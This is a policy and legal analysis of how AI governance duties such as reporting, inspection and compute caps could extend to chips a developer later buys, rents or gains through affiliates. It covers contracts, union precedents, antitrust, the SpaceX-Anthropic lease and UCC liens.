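# Binding AI developers' future compute acquisitions to governance obligations

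## What does it mean to bind chips that a developer does not yet have?

AI developers train and run their models on AI chips, which are processors built for AI work in data centres, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Compute is the processing capacity these chips supply, whether the developer owns or rents them. Many proposals for governing AI attach obligations to a developer's compute, because large models need a lot of it and chips are physical objects that people can count and visit. An obligation might require the developer to report its large training runs, admit inspectors, stay under a limit, or stop training if a stated condition is met. The beneficiary of an obligation is the regulator, company or international body that can enforce it.

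A developer will probably have far more chips a year after an obligation takes effect than it had at the start. Lenders have long dealt with a similar problem, since a bank that lends against a shop's goods wants a claim on next month's goods as well as today's. They usually use an after-acquired clause, which extends an agreement to property the borrower obtains after signing. Extending a governance obligation automatically is harder, partly because developers get compute by several routes, most of which do not make them owners of the chips.

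### How developers obtain compute

The simplest way for a developer to acquire chips is to buy them outright, but fewer leading developers do this than one might expect. Before SpaceX bought it, xAI was the only major company devoted purely to AI that owned most of the compute it used, according to the *FAQ* on chip ownership from Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates how much AI compute exists and who has it. This may be changing, as Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reportedly planned to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026.

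A buyer can also spread the cost through vendor finance or equipment leasing, two options listed in Clifford Chance's *GPU infrastructure* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the market. A developer that buys chips with a loan owns them, although the lender will often take a security interest, meaning a claim on the chips that secures repayment. If the developer leases the chips instead, it does not own them. A&O Shearman's *GPUaaS*, from another law firm, describes buy-and-lease deals in which a specialist financier takes ownership of the GPUs because the company operating them does not want to own hardware that will soon be out of date.

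Developers can also rent compute from a cloud provider, which keeps the chips in a data centre and charges for access over a network. The customer never has physical control of the chips, but its degree of control over the machines varies. A&O Shearman describes a range from software services, where the provider manages everything, to "bare metal" service, where the provider sets aside whole machines for a single customer. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) attributes virtually all of OpenAI's and Anthropic's capacity to their cloud partners. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic rented mainly from Amazon and Google in 2025 and added SpaceX and CoreWeave in 2026. There can be more than one provider between the chips and the customer, since Microsoft rents some capacity from smaller AI cloud companies and then rents it to its own customers.

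Because developers can rent chips, those a developer "does not yet have" include many that already exist. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-supplied developers together probably had access to less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest was running in other organisations' data centres, and a developer could gain some of it by signing a contract. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, xAI's data centre in Memphis, which has the capacity of about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips. No chip had to move or change owner, and Epoch AI now lists SpaceXAI (xAI under its new parent) as the site's owner and Anthropic as its user.

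Finally, another company in the same group, or a company set up for a single deal, may hold the chips. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are part of parent companies that own enormous fleets of chips and allot some of them to AI research. Each parent is an affiliate of its lab, meaning a company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under the same control. Financing vehicles are a less obvious case. In 2025 Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl formed a joint venture for a two-gigawatt project in Louisiana, which raised over $27 billion of debt. According to Clifford Chance, a special purpose vehicle that Blue Owl created issued the debt, Meta took a four-year lease with renewal terms, and the asset stayed off Meta's balance sheet. An obligation limited to the assets in Meta's accounts would not cover the site.

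### Duties on a person, on a chip and on a use

Whether an obligation covers a new chip depends a good deal on what the obligation attaches to. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper on how governments might lose the ability to restrain AI, proposes obligations that attach to different things.

One proposal would require developers to report their hardware stockpiles. This duty would bind a legal person, here a company, and its wording would determine whether it covers chips the company acquires later. A rule covering "all AI chips you hold" would include a chip that arrives tomorrow, and the company would have to count it in its next report. A rule that refers to a schedule of serial numbers would cover only the chips listed. Under either wording, the duty would not bind a sister company or a cloud provider, because each is a separate legal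 person.

Barnett also wants the next generation of AI chips to carry location-tracking mechanisms that nobody can switch off, so that a chip must attest to its location in order to function. (Attestation is a cryptographically signed statement by a device about its identity, software or activity.) Unlike a promise by the developer, this requirement still applies when a subsidiary, cloud provider or later buyer has the chip. But the mechanism has to be built into each new chip, so a rule for all future chips must bind the companies that make them. Barnett thinks it is easier to intervene at this stage, because a handful of factories produce virtually all high-end AI chips and tracking new production looks considerably easier than tracking chips already delivered to buyers.

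A ban on training runs above a certain amount of compute restricts a use of chips, whatever hardware does the training, so it doesn't need to mention rented or borrowed chips separately. Of the three, this fits future compute most naturally, and it would be enough if uses were easy to see. Because they are hard to see, Barnett's plan adds duties about hardware. States would consolidate large clusters into monitored data centres, ensure that only those centres received new chips, and use monitoring devices to check that nobody ran prohibited training. The devices would ideally distinguish training from inference (running a model after training), but Barnett says this work still has to move beyond prototypes and demonstrations. A developer might also split one large run across many small clusters, each of which the rules allow.

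It can also be unclear which uses of chips an obligation covers. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own chips for its own customers, and Epoch AI's high estimate is that this capacity is about a quarter the size of OpenAI's first-party fleet. OpenAI may be unable to redirect those chips to research. Whoever drafts the obligation has to decide whether to include them, and either choice might be sensible. An obligation on "the developer's training runs" would exclude them, while one on "compute that runs the developer's models" would include them.

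### Three tests for any mechanism

Contracts, liens, statutes, export licences, treaties and on-chip devices can all extend an obligation to cover compute that a developer acquires later. We can compare them fairly by asking three questions about each.

1. Does the obligation attach to the new chip without a further act?
2. Does it bind anyone besides the developer?
3. Can a breach be seen?

A further act might be a signature, a filing, an amended schedule or the installation of a device. The developer can delay, forget or decline any of these. If the mechanism requires a further act for every delivery, the developer has in effect only agreed to agree again, and the beneficiary must seek that agreement just when the developer has new chips and plans for them.

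The question about other parties matters because the user of a chip is often not its owner. Epoch AI calculate that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI can promise to admit an inspector, but that promise alone does not give the inspector access to an Oracle data centre. However, because ownership is so concentrated, a mechanism that bound those five companies would cover a great deal of hardware.

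The most likely breach is hard to detect, because a developer can leave a batch of chips out of its report and the report will still look complete. Outsiders can only roughly estimate what the total should be. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives Google DeepMind a 90% range of about 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. (An H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, measured by peak 8-bit operations.) Even for OpenAI, which has published its power capacity, the range is 1.25 to 2.19 million. Both ranges are too wide to reveal an undeclared batch of 150,000.

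### A developer with 250,000 chips

Suppose a developer owns 100,000 AI chips and accepts a duty to report large training runs and admit an inspector. Over the next year it gains the equivalent of 150,000 more. It buys 60,000 with cash and 30,000 with a loan. A subsidiary acquires 20,000, the developer rents 30,000 from a cloud provider, and 10,000 come with another company that merges into it. The table shows how the duty's wording would have to widen to cover each batch, in order of how much widening each one needs.

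| Batch | Chips | Owner | Wording that covers it | Running total covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original stock | 100,000 | Developer | A list of chips | 100,000 (40%) |
| Cash purchase | 60,000 | Developer | "Chips the developer owns now or later" | 160,000 (64%) |
| Purchase loan | 30,000 | Developer, subject to the lender's claim | The same | 190,000 (76%) |
| Merger | 10,000 | Developer, after the merger | The same, if it has no exception for mergers | 200,000 (80%) |
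| Subsidiary | 20,000 | Subsidiary | "... and chips its affiliates own" | 220,000 (88%) |
| Cloud rental | 30,000 | Cloud provider | "... and chips it rents or uses" | 250,000 (100%) |

The last column shows only what the developer has promised, not whether the subsidiary, the lender or the cloud provider has to honour that promise. When the developer rents chips, it can meet the reporting half of this duty by itself, because it knows what training runs it carried out, but it can admit an inspector to the provider's building only if the provider agrees.

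This hypothetical developer is also easier to draft for than real ones, because it owns 80% of its compute. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of theirs, so a clause about chips "the developer owns now or later" would cover very little of their compute, even though it sounds broad.

The smaller rows matter too. Meta used 16,000 H100s to train Llama 3 405B, which took around twice as much training computation as GPT-4. If the chips in the example are about as powerful as an H100, the subsidiary's 20,000 could do a run of that size, and a duty that covered only the other 92% of the fleet would not reveal it. Barnett likewise argues that even in a country where most chips are easy to track, the untracked remainder may be enough for a large, unmonitored training run.

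### How quickly a fixed list goes out of date

The worst case in the table is the duty that covers only the original chips, and it gets worse each year. Say the developer starts with an amount of compute C and multiplies its total by g every year. After t years it has C × g^t. If a fraction f of the original chips is still in use, the duty covers f × C. Dividing one by the other removes C, so the size of the developer makes no difference:

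share still covered = f / g^t

With g = 2.5 and no retirements (f = 1), the duty covers 40% of the developer's compute after one year (the example above), 16% after two and 6.4% after three.

A value of 2.5 for g is close to the latest global figures. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, and in November that compute capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year. The October figure describes additions, but the formula needs the growth of the installed stock. If additions keep growing at a steady rate and nobody retires any chips, the stock ends up growing at that rate too. After a surge in additions, though, the stock grows faster than that for a while, and Epoch AI put the growth in additions at roughly sixfold in 2023. That fits the other estimates, in which the global stock about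 tripled in 2025 and, according to Epoch AI, total available capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. Additions show signs of slowing further, but these signs are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations.

Pilz and colleagues (2025) also report the figure 2.5. According to Epoch AI's summary, it is the yearly growth in performance of the leading machines in a dataset of over 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025. It does not describe any one developer's total holdings.

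Individual developers' compute has grown faster than the world's. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.74 million at the end of 2025, roughly quadrupling each year. If OpenAI had accepted a duty in December 2023 that covered only the chips it was then using, that duty would have applied to about 6% of its compute two years later. Anthropic grew from an estimated 209,000 to 1.19 million in 2025, so a duty limited to the chips it was using at the start of that year would have covered about 18% of its compute by the end.

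| Yearly growth (g) | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 (working figure) | 40% | 16% | 6.4% |
| 3.3 (world capacity since 2022) | 30% | 9.2% | 2.8% |
| 4 (OpenAI, 2023 to 2025) | 25% | 6.3% | 1.6% |

Developers cannot quadruple their compute every year for long. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15 to 20% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's illustration, two developers start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the global stock triples, so they use about 80% of it within five years. Before then, their growth would have to slow towards the world's, or the world's would have to speed up. Even if a developer's annual growth slowed from fourfold to threefold to 2.5-fold, a fixed list of chips would cover only 3.3% of its compute after those three years.

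Retirements make little difference at first, because OpenAI reportedly rents mostly on long contracts, so its chips stay in the fleet for several years and f stays near 1. Later retirements lower the share further. If a quarter of the original chips had been retired by the third year, the share would be 4.8% instead of 6.4%.

A more serious weakness of the formula is that it treats all compute alike. One of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips has about 2.5 times the capacity of an H100, and a developer will usually want its newest hardware for its largest training runs. If a duty to report large runs applied only to the original chips, the developer might therefore have no runs to report within a year or so, even though the duty still covered 40% of the fleet.

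The same arithmetic favours a duty that applies only to new chips, such as Barnett's location-tracking requirement. It would cover none of the example developer's compute on the first day, 60% after one year, 84% after two and almost 94% after three. The developer would still have its 100,000 older chips, which the duty would not cover and which are enough for six training runs on the scale of Llama 3 at once.

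## Can a contract cover chips acquired later, and whom does it bind?

A contract can cover chips a developer acquires later if its definitions are broad enough, because people can make promises about property they do not have yet. Binding anyone besides the developer is harder, because a contract usually creates duties only for the parties who agreed to it.

### Writing a promise about future compute

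The phrase "now owned or later acquired" deals with time. It covers a chip that the developer buys next year, but arguably not one that it rents, since renting a chip is not the same as acquiring it. "Owned, leased or used" closes that gap. Adding "controlled affiliates" brings in the developer's subsidiaries, and "successors and assigns" is there for a company that takes the developer's place after a merger or takes over the contract. A short clause with all of these might read:

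> 1. "Covered Compute" means every AI chip that the Developer or a Controlled Affiliate owns, leases or uses, now or later, including through a cloud service.
> 2. "Controlled Affiliate" means any entity that the Developer now or later has the power to direct, through votes, contract or otherwise.
> 3. The Developer shall report every Large Training Run on Covered Compute to the Beneficiary, and shall ensure that the Beneficiary's inspectors can enter any site that holds Covered Compute.
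> 4. The Developer shall have each new Controlled Affiliate sign this agreement within ten days, and before that affiliate starts a Large Training Run.
> 5. The Developer shall not use a provider's chips until the provider has agreed in writing to admit the inspectors.
> 6. This agreement binds the Developer's successors and assigns. The Developer shall not merge into another company, or transfer its AI business to one, unless that company assumes this agreement in writing.

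A real agreement would also have to define a large training run and limit what "uses" covers. A developer whose staff consult another company's chatbot is in a sense using that company's chips, but that doesn't warrant an inspection. One sensible option could be to count only chips on which the developer can run training software it chooses.

Here is how the clause treats the five batches that the example developer gained in a year.

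| Route | Chips | When the clause starts to apply | Whose cooperation an inspection needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash purchase | 60,000 | When the developer becomes the owner | The developer's |
| Purchase loan | 30,000 | When the developer becomes the owner | The developer's, unless it defaults and the lender takes the chips |
| Subsidiary | 20,000 | When the subsidiary gets the chips | The subsidiary's, which the developer can compel |
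| Cloud rental | 30,000 | When the developer can use the chips | The provider's |
| Merger into the developer | 10,000 | When the merger completes | The developer's |

The reporting duty applies to all 250,000 chips without anyone amending the agreement. The developer can arrange inspections itself for 220,000 of them (88%), assuming they are in buildings that it or its subsidiary runs. For the 30,000 rented chips, it depends on the provider. Paragraph 5 is meant to address this by having the developer promise not to rent those chips if the provider refuses to admit inspectors. But if the developer breaks that promise, the inspector still has no right to enter the provider's building. For heavy renters such as OpenAI and Anthropic, nearly the whole inspection duty would depend on paragraph 5.

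The clause also gives the beneficiary no advance notice of new chips. *Portability of AI Compute Infrastructure in AI Acquisitions* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown's guide for companies that buy AI businesses, warns that a company may have secured compute through binding letters of intent, capacity reservations, prepayments or off-balance-sheet financing, none of which has to appear on its list of material contracts. A beneficiary that wants to know about new capacity before it starts running should ask the developer to report these arrangements too.

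### A precedent from supermarkets

American unions have used similar wording for decades. In an after-acquired store clause, an employer agrees to recognise a union at stores it opens or acquires later. The supermarket chain Kroger had one with the Meat Cutters union, covering stores that "are, or will be, owned, leased, or operated by the Employer", and a less explicit one with the Retail Clerks. According to the National Labor Relations Board's decision in *Kroger Co* (1974), Kroger opened 27 new stores between November 1966 and August 1972 and recognised the unions at every one, virtually automatically and without an election.

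In 1972, Kroger moved two existing stores in Texas from its non-union Dallas division into the Houston division, which the contracts covered. The unions had signed cards from a majority of the workers they wanted to represent, but Kroger refused to recognise the unions and asked for elections. The NLRB sided with Kroger, partly because the clauses used general language about unspecified future stores. A federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, disagreed in *Retail Clerks Intern. Ass'n Local No. 455, AFL-CIO v. N.L.R.B* (1975). It reasoned that Kroger could already seek an election without any contract, so the clause would have given the union nothing unless Kroger was giving up that right.

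The NLRB accepted this reading when the case came back to it (219 NLRB 388, 1975), but required the union to have majority support at the new store. It said it would impose this condition "as a matter of law" even though the clauses did not mention it (quoted in Board member Walsh's dissent in the NLRB's *Shaw's Supermarkets*, 2004). In an earlier case, the NLRB had found that an employer and a union broke the law by using such a clause to add a third store to a two-store group without majority support at the new store. The D.C. Circuit (2026) restated in July that proof of majority support remains the test when an employer recognises a union without an election.

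Kroger's case shows that a company can make an enforceable promise about places that do not yet exist and that nobody has listed. But the company and the union could not sign away the choice of workers who had no part in the bargain. Although chips make no such choice, a developer likewise cannot sign away a cloud provider's rights over its own buildings. The beneficiary of a compute contract would also lack some of the union's advantages. Federal labour law made Kroger's refusal an unfair labour practice, which a specialised agency could act on, while the beneficiary would ordinarily have to sue for breach of contract.

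Other disputes show how much depends on a clause's exact wording. Smith's Management Corporation, the other employer in the appeals court case, had deleted the words "and future" from its clause before signing, and the NLRB ordered it to sign the contract as negotiated. The supermarket chain Shaw's had recognised its union at 16 new stores since 1989, but refused to do so at a store in Mansfield, Massachusetts. The NLRB, with Walsh dissenting, ordered a hearing because the clause did not specify which employees it covered or how the union should prove its majority. A compute contract could run into the same difficulty after years of smooth reporting if, for instance, the developer starts using a new kind of processor and denies that it is an "AI chip". It would help if the contract named a neutral expert to decide such questions quickly.

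### Parents, buyers and successors

Paragraph 4 of the draft clause relies on a developer's power to instruct its subsidiaries, but a developer cannot instruct its parent or a sister company that the parent controls. A lab inside a large technology group may hold few chips in its own name, so a beneficiary should insist that the parent sign as well. Otherwise the group can order its next chips through a company that the contract doesn't bind.

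The same problem can appear later, if somebody buys the developer. What happens then depends on the form of the deal. If the buyer purchases the developer's shares, the developer is still the same legal person and its promises continue, but the buyer has not made them and can put new chips elsewhere in the group. If the developer merges into the buyer, the surviving company normally inherits its contracts. A buyer that purchases only the chips or the AI business does not normally take on the seller's promises unless it agrees to, which is why paragraph 6 requires its written agreement. (Restrictions that stay with the chips themselves are a separate matter.)

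Cloud providers already protect themselves against such changes. According to Mayer Brown, AI compute contracts often forbid the customer to assign the contract without the provider's consent, and many treat a change in who controls the customer as an assignment. Some also bar the provider's competitors from using the compute. So a company's acquirer may not get its rented compute, or may have to pay more for it. A governance agreement could similarly require the beneficiary's consent to any change of control. The developer could challenge a refusal if the agreement says consent is "not to be unreasonably withheld", but would have little leverage if the beneficiary may refuse "in its sole discretion".

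### Who can enforce the promise, and what they would get

Suppose a developer makes its promise to a cloud provider, in a contract that also mentions a public safety institute. The provider can sue if the developer breaks the promise, but it may not want to upset a large customer. American contract law also lets an outsider sue if the parties intended the promise to benefit that outsider, who is then called an intended third-party beneficiary. Someone who would merely happen to gain is an incidental beneficiary and cannot sue. Nearly everyone would gain from safer training, so a court would probably treat an ordinary member of the public as incidental. The contract should therefore name the institute and state that it may sue.

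Even then, the developer and the provider might amend the contract to remove the promise. Under the usual American rule, they can do so until the institute has materially relied on the promise, sued on it, or accepted it at their request, unless the contract forbids the change. A drafter can add a term making any amendment invalid without the institute's written consent. Having the institute sign as a full party is simpler and avoids most of the argument about intentions.

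The institute may win the case and still not get what it wants, because courts usually award money for a broken contract. Damages compensate for a loss, and a safety institute that never received a report has lost hardly any money. The institute can argue that this makes damages inadequate and ask for specific performance, an order to do what the contract requires. A judge might well order the developer to hand over a report or allow an inspection. Judges are more reluctant to issue orders they would have to supervise for months, such as one to keep every future cluster under a limit. The training run may also be over by the time the court rules.

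The parties can instead fix a sum in advance. American courts will generally enforce it if it is a reasonable estimate of the likely loss, but not if its purpose is to punish, and a sum large enough to deter a leading developer could easily look like punishment. Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the compute it has agreed to supply, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* (2026). A payment of $1 billion would be about ten days' rent to that one supplier. (A developer could also give security for its promise, so that the beneficiary has a claim on property as well as a right to sue.)

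### Can the owners simply undo it?

Some people doubt that a company can bind itself at all. If it writes a compute limit into its charter, the board and shareholders can usually vote to change the charter. If a non-profit owner is supposed to enforce the limit, the non-profit's board can decide not to. A more drastic design would destroy the company's chips if it broke the limit, but this would hurt its lenders, and a government that considered the company important would probably step in. The company could also issue a trusted outsider shares that carry votes only if the company breaks the limit, but the outsider would then have a stake, perhaps worth billions, in the company they were supposed to restrain.

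These are good objections to limits that only insiders can enforce. But an outsider with a contract keeps its rights even if the developer's owners replace the board and rewrite the charter. The contract can also require the outsider's consent to amendments, mergers and transfers of the AI business. The owners would have to weigh the cost of a breach, including any agreed payment and the loss of contracts that depend on compliance.

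The promise could still be evaded or waived. Shareholders are not normally parties to the company's contracts, so they could fund a new company that hires the same researchers and buys new chips. The outsider might also agree to release the developer, especially if it earns money from the developer's growth. The best counterparty is therefore one that gains little from a waiver, such as a public body. Requiring several unrelated counterparties to agree to any change would also make a waiver harder to get.

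### SpaceX's lease to Anthropic

Unlike most counterparties, a supplier can act without first going to court, because it can switch off its own machines. In May 2026, just after Anthropic agreed to rent Colossus 1, Elon Musk wrote on X that SpaceX reserved the right "to reclaim the compute if their AI engages in actions that harm humanity". The software developer Simon Willison (2026), who reported the post in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, presumed that Musk himself would decide what counted as harm, and called this a new supply chain risk for Anthropic.

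Anthropic may never have agreed to this condition. Roytburg wrote in Fortune (*Elon Musk called Anthropic 'evil' 3 months ago*, 2026) that the condition was absent from the formal press release and that the contract might not include it either. Two weeks later SpaceX published its investor prospectus. The passage Willison (2026) quotes sets a price of $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 and lets either side terminate on 90 days' notice, but contains no condition about harm. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported the same terms.

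Musk then described a much shorter commitment. In late May he said that the deal was a 180-day lease that either side could cancel on 90 days' notice, and that SpaceX had asked for the short term, according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. He added that SpaceX would not leave Anthropic stranded but might need the capacity back if compute became very scarce. The 180 days may be the sum of two periods in the prospectus, which Tesla Mag's *SpaceX loue 325 000 GPU à Anthropic pour 1,25 milliard par mois* (2026) gives as three months without a right to cancel, followed by 90 days' notice.

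The companies have since changed the terms. Anthropic disclosed on 10 November that it had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion under agreements that run into 2029. Either side can cancel with 90 days' notice, starting in January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, worked out from Anthropic's October filing that the first agreement could end in early April 2027 at the soonest and the second at the end of May.

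Once those dates pass, SpaceX will not need a harm condition to take its chips back, because it can give notice for any reason. When reports suggested that Anthropic might stop renting in mid-2027, Musk replied that SpaceX would happily take the capacity back but that he expected the opposite, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026). A harm condition would add something only if it let SpaceX act before those dates or faster than 90 days, since many training runs can be completed in that time.

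Even a clear and fast condition would apply only to SpaceX's chips. If SpaceX took them back, Anthropic would still have its compute from Amazon, Google and others. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) reports that Anthropic's November filing disclosed about $900.9 billion in total commitments, substantially all for computing and infrastructure. The SpaceX ceiling of $120.5 billion is about 13% of that. Anthropic is also starting to lease chips directly and have them hosted in dedicated data centres. A supplier's condition covers later chips only if the customer rents them from the same supplier under the same terms. That could happen with SpaceX, since Musk says Anthropic will probably want another 10 gigawatts from it. Covering all of Anthropic's compute this way would require every supplier to include the condition, or Anthropic to promise somebody that it would rent only from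 suppliers that did.

SpaceX also has a conflict of interest in judging Anthropic's conduct, since it develops the competing Grok models and could use the reclaimed chips for them. A contract with a condition like Musk's should define the harm and let an independent party decide whether it has happened.

### When competitors promise each other

Developers could also each promise to limit their compute as long as the others do. A rival has a strong motive to object when a developer cheats. But American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, so the same promise can be lawful or very risky depending on who makes it and to whom.

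Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explains why a mutual cap on AI chips could violate US antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts usually condemn agreements among competitors to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output "per se", meaning without considering the justification. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harms. A mutual cap would probably look like a restriction on output, because developers need the chips to train and run their products, so a safety motive might not make it legal.

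Felstead assesses four ways, proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, to organise a pause in development after a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. If each developer decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little antitrust risk. If the developers sign a contract with one another to pause, the risk is considerable. Each developer might instead sign a separate contract with the same outside auditor, who tells all of them to stop when one model fails. Felstead thinks this could still function as a coordinated restriction, although an independent auditor and objective tests would give the developers a better argument for applying the rule of reason. If the law requires the pause, complying does not violate antitrust law.

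OpenAI's Charter commits it to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. Felstead argues that a commitment only to stop competing might count as OpenAI's own decision rather than an agreement. But OpenAI would presumably need that project's consent to assist it, and the resulting arrangement might be an illegal agreement to restrict output.

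Extending these promises to later chips matters more for a cap than for a reporting duty. A cap that covers every chip the parties later buy or rent prevents them from expanding at all, so it restricts output more than a cap on today's chips. A duty to report training runs leaves each developer free to expand, and covering later chips adds little risk as long as competitors do not see the reports. Felstead warns that exchanging commercially sensitive information can help competitors coordinate even without a formal agreement. A developer's chip orders could reveal a good deal about its plans, so the reports should go to an independent body that keeps them confidential.

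The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some protection. Courts apply the rule of reason to qualifying joint ventures, and those that notify the government can limit their exposure to actual damages instead of triple damages. Shared safety testing would probably qualify, but Felstead thinks the act's exclusions may rule out a development pause. He suggests an exception for pauses that respond to a specific safety trigger and are transparent, time-limited and open to review. A temporary halt to large training runs might qualify for that exception, even if it covered rented chips and chips bought after signing. A permanent cap on all future compute would not, so developers that wanted one would face less legal risk if they asked a legislature to impose it.

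## Can a lien attach automatically to chips bought later?

A lien can attach to chips a developer buys later, without a new signature for each delivery. Because a lien is a claim on the chips themselves, it can also bind people who never agreed to it, such as the developer's other creditors. But lien law developed to help creditors get paid, whereas a safety institute would mainly want training reports and inspections.

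The American rules are in Article 9 of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model law that every state has enacted with small variations. Under Article 9, a lien that an owner grants by agreement is called a security interest. The owner is called the debtor, the lienholder the secured party, and the property the collateral.

### How the lien reaches a new chip

Section 9-204 permits the after-acquired clause. New York's version, in the New York State Senate's *After-acquired Property; Future Advances* (2025), lets a security agreement cover collateral that the debtor acquires after signing. The exceptions are commercial tort claims (roughly, a business's right to sue over a wrong) and most consumer goods, neither of which includes AI chips in a data centre.

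The security interest takes effect, or "attaches", once three conditions in section 9-203 hold. The New York State Senate's *Attachment and Enforceability of Security Interest* (2014) gives them as follows, leaving aside some special rules for collateral that the secured party already possesses or controls:

1. Somebody has given value for the security interest.
2. The debtor has rights in the collateral, or the power to transfer rights in it.
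3. The debtor has signed a security agreement that describes the collateral.

The parties can meet the requirements for value and a signed agreement on the first day. For a future chip, the only remaining requirement is that the developer, as debtor, has rights in it, which it gains by buying the chip. The lien then attaches at once, even if the secured party doesn't know about the purchase. This can happen before delivery, because a buyer may gain rights in goods when the seller sets specific units aside for it.

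A safety institute with no money to lend could still give value for a lien. Under the UCC, value includes anything that would support an ordinary contract, such as a promise to keep the developer's reports confidential. Taking the lien as security for an existing claim also counts as giving value, so a developer could grant the lien to back a duty it already owes.

The description needs more care. Under section 9-108, a security agreement that covers "all the debtor's assets" is too vague to work. According to the text from the New Hampshire General Court, a description can instead use a list, a category, a quantity, a formula, or another method that lets people determine objectively what it covers. "All AI chips, and all servers containing them, that the Developer owns now or acquires later" should pass if the agreement defines an AI chip. A list of serial numbers would pass too, but it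 would cover nothing new. An official comment reprinted by the Maine Legislature explains that the description serves as evidence of what the parties agreed. (The public filing that warns other creditors can simply cover "all assets".)

### Can it secure a safety duty?

Most security interests secure loans, but the definition in section 1-201 is wider. It covers an interest that "secures payment or performance of an obligation", as quoted by the legal education publisher PLI. Filing reports and admitting inspectors are both ways of performing an obligation, so the definition does not rule out a security interest that secures a duty to do either.

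Suppose the developer with 100,000 chips secures its duty to report large training runs and admit inspectors by granting a public safety institute a lien over all its present and future AI chips. The lien attaches to the original chips on signing and to each later batch when the developer becomes its owner. No published agreement appears to use an after-acquired clause to secure an AI safety duty, and no court has tested this application of the general rules.

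The main difficulty is working out how much the lien is worth to the institute. A secured party that sells the collateral can keep enough to cover the secured obligation and its costs, and any surplus goes to lower-ranking creditors or back to the debtor. The obligation on a loan is the unpaid balance, but if the debtor fails to deliver a report, someone has to estimate the breach's value in money, which is as hard here as in a claim for damages.

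The parties could agree on a sum in advance and have the lien secure both that sum and the duty. Collateral doesn't make an excessive sum enforceable, however, because the limit on contractual penalties still applies. The lien therefore makes the institute more likely to collect what a court would award, but doesn't increase the award.

### Who ranks first

When more than one creditor has a lien on the same chip, priority determines who gets paid first. Priority ordinarily goes to the first creditor to file publicly or to "perfect" its lien, which means taking the steps that make it effective against other creditors. If the institute files in January and a bank files in March, the institute comes first, even on chips the developer buys in June.

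A large exception applies to purchase-money security interests, which secure the credit that paid for a particular purchase. Under section 9-324, a lender with such an interest can outrank an earlier lien on goods other than inventory or livestock. The Massachusetts General Court's *Priority of Purchase-money Security Interests* and the New York State Senate's *Priority of Purchase-money Security Interests* (2025) both require the lender to perfect its interest no later than 20 days after the debtor receives possession.

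Suppose the developer receives 30,000 chips on 1 June, bought with a loan. Although the institute filed in January, the lender outranks it, but only if the lender files by 21 June. A neighbouring section, published by the New York State Senate, also protects a lender that files within the 20 days against any buyer, lessee or court-judgment creditor whose rights arose between the lien's attachment and the filing. The institute therefore couldn't get ahead by suing the developer and having the sheriff seize the chips before the lender files.

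This exception is sensible because, without it, the first creditor with an after-acquired clause could block later borrowing. Few lenders would pay for new equipment and then rank second on it. The exception matters a good deal in this market. A Morningstar analyst told Fortune (2026) that specialist AI cloud companies use manufacturer financing and leases alongside loans, bonds and share issues.

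If the 30,000 chips cost $1 billion and the lender financed 71.42% of that, the share in one of the CoreWeave loans described below, the developer would owe the lender about $714 million. A forced sale for $800 million would then leave $86 million for the institute, before costs and interest, while a sale for $600 million would leave nothing. The developer's repayments would reduce the loan over time, but the chips would also lose value.

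The 20-day rule applies to equipment, which includes chips a developer uses for its own training. Chips that a company holds to lease out can count as inventory. In that case, a purchase-money lender normally has to perfect before the debtor receives the chips and notify earlier lienholders who have filed. That would suit the institute better, since it would hear about the loan before the chips arrived.

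Creditors can also change the ranking by agreement. A lender is unlikely to give up first place without getting much in return, but the institute may not need first place. It could let the lender be paid first and ask only that, if the lender takes the chips, it sells them to buyers who accept the reporting and inspection duties. The lender would get less for the chips, because fewer people would bid.

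### Rented chips, subsidiaries and mergers

A lien attaches only to what the person granting it has. The table shows how far the developer's lien extends in the running example, assuming the original 100,000 chips had no earlier liens.

| Batch | Chips | Does the developer's lien attach? | Who may rank ahead of the institute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original stock | 100,000 | Yes, on signing | Nobody |
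| Cash purchase | 60,000 | Yes, on purchase | Nobody, if the institute filed first |
| Purchase loan | 30,000 | Yes, on purchase | The lender, if it perfects in time |
| Merger into the developer | 10,000 | Yes, on completion | The merged company's existing lenders |
| Subsidiary | 20,000 | Only if the subsidiary grants a lien | The subsidiary's existing lenders |
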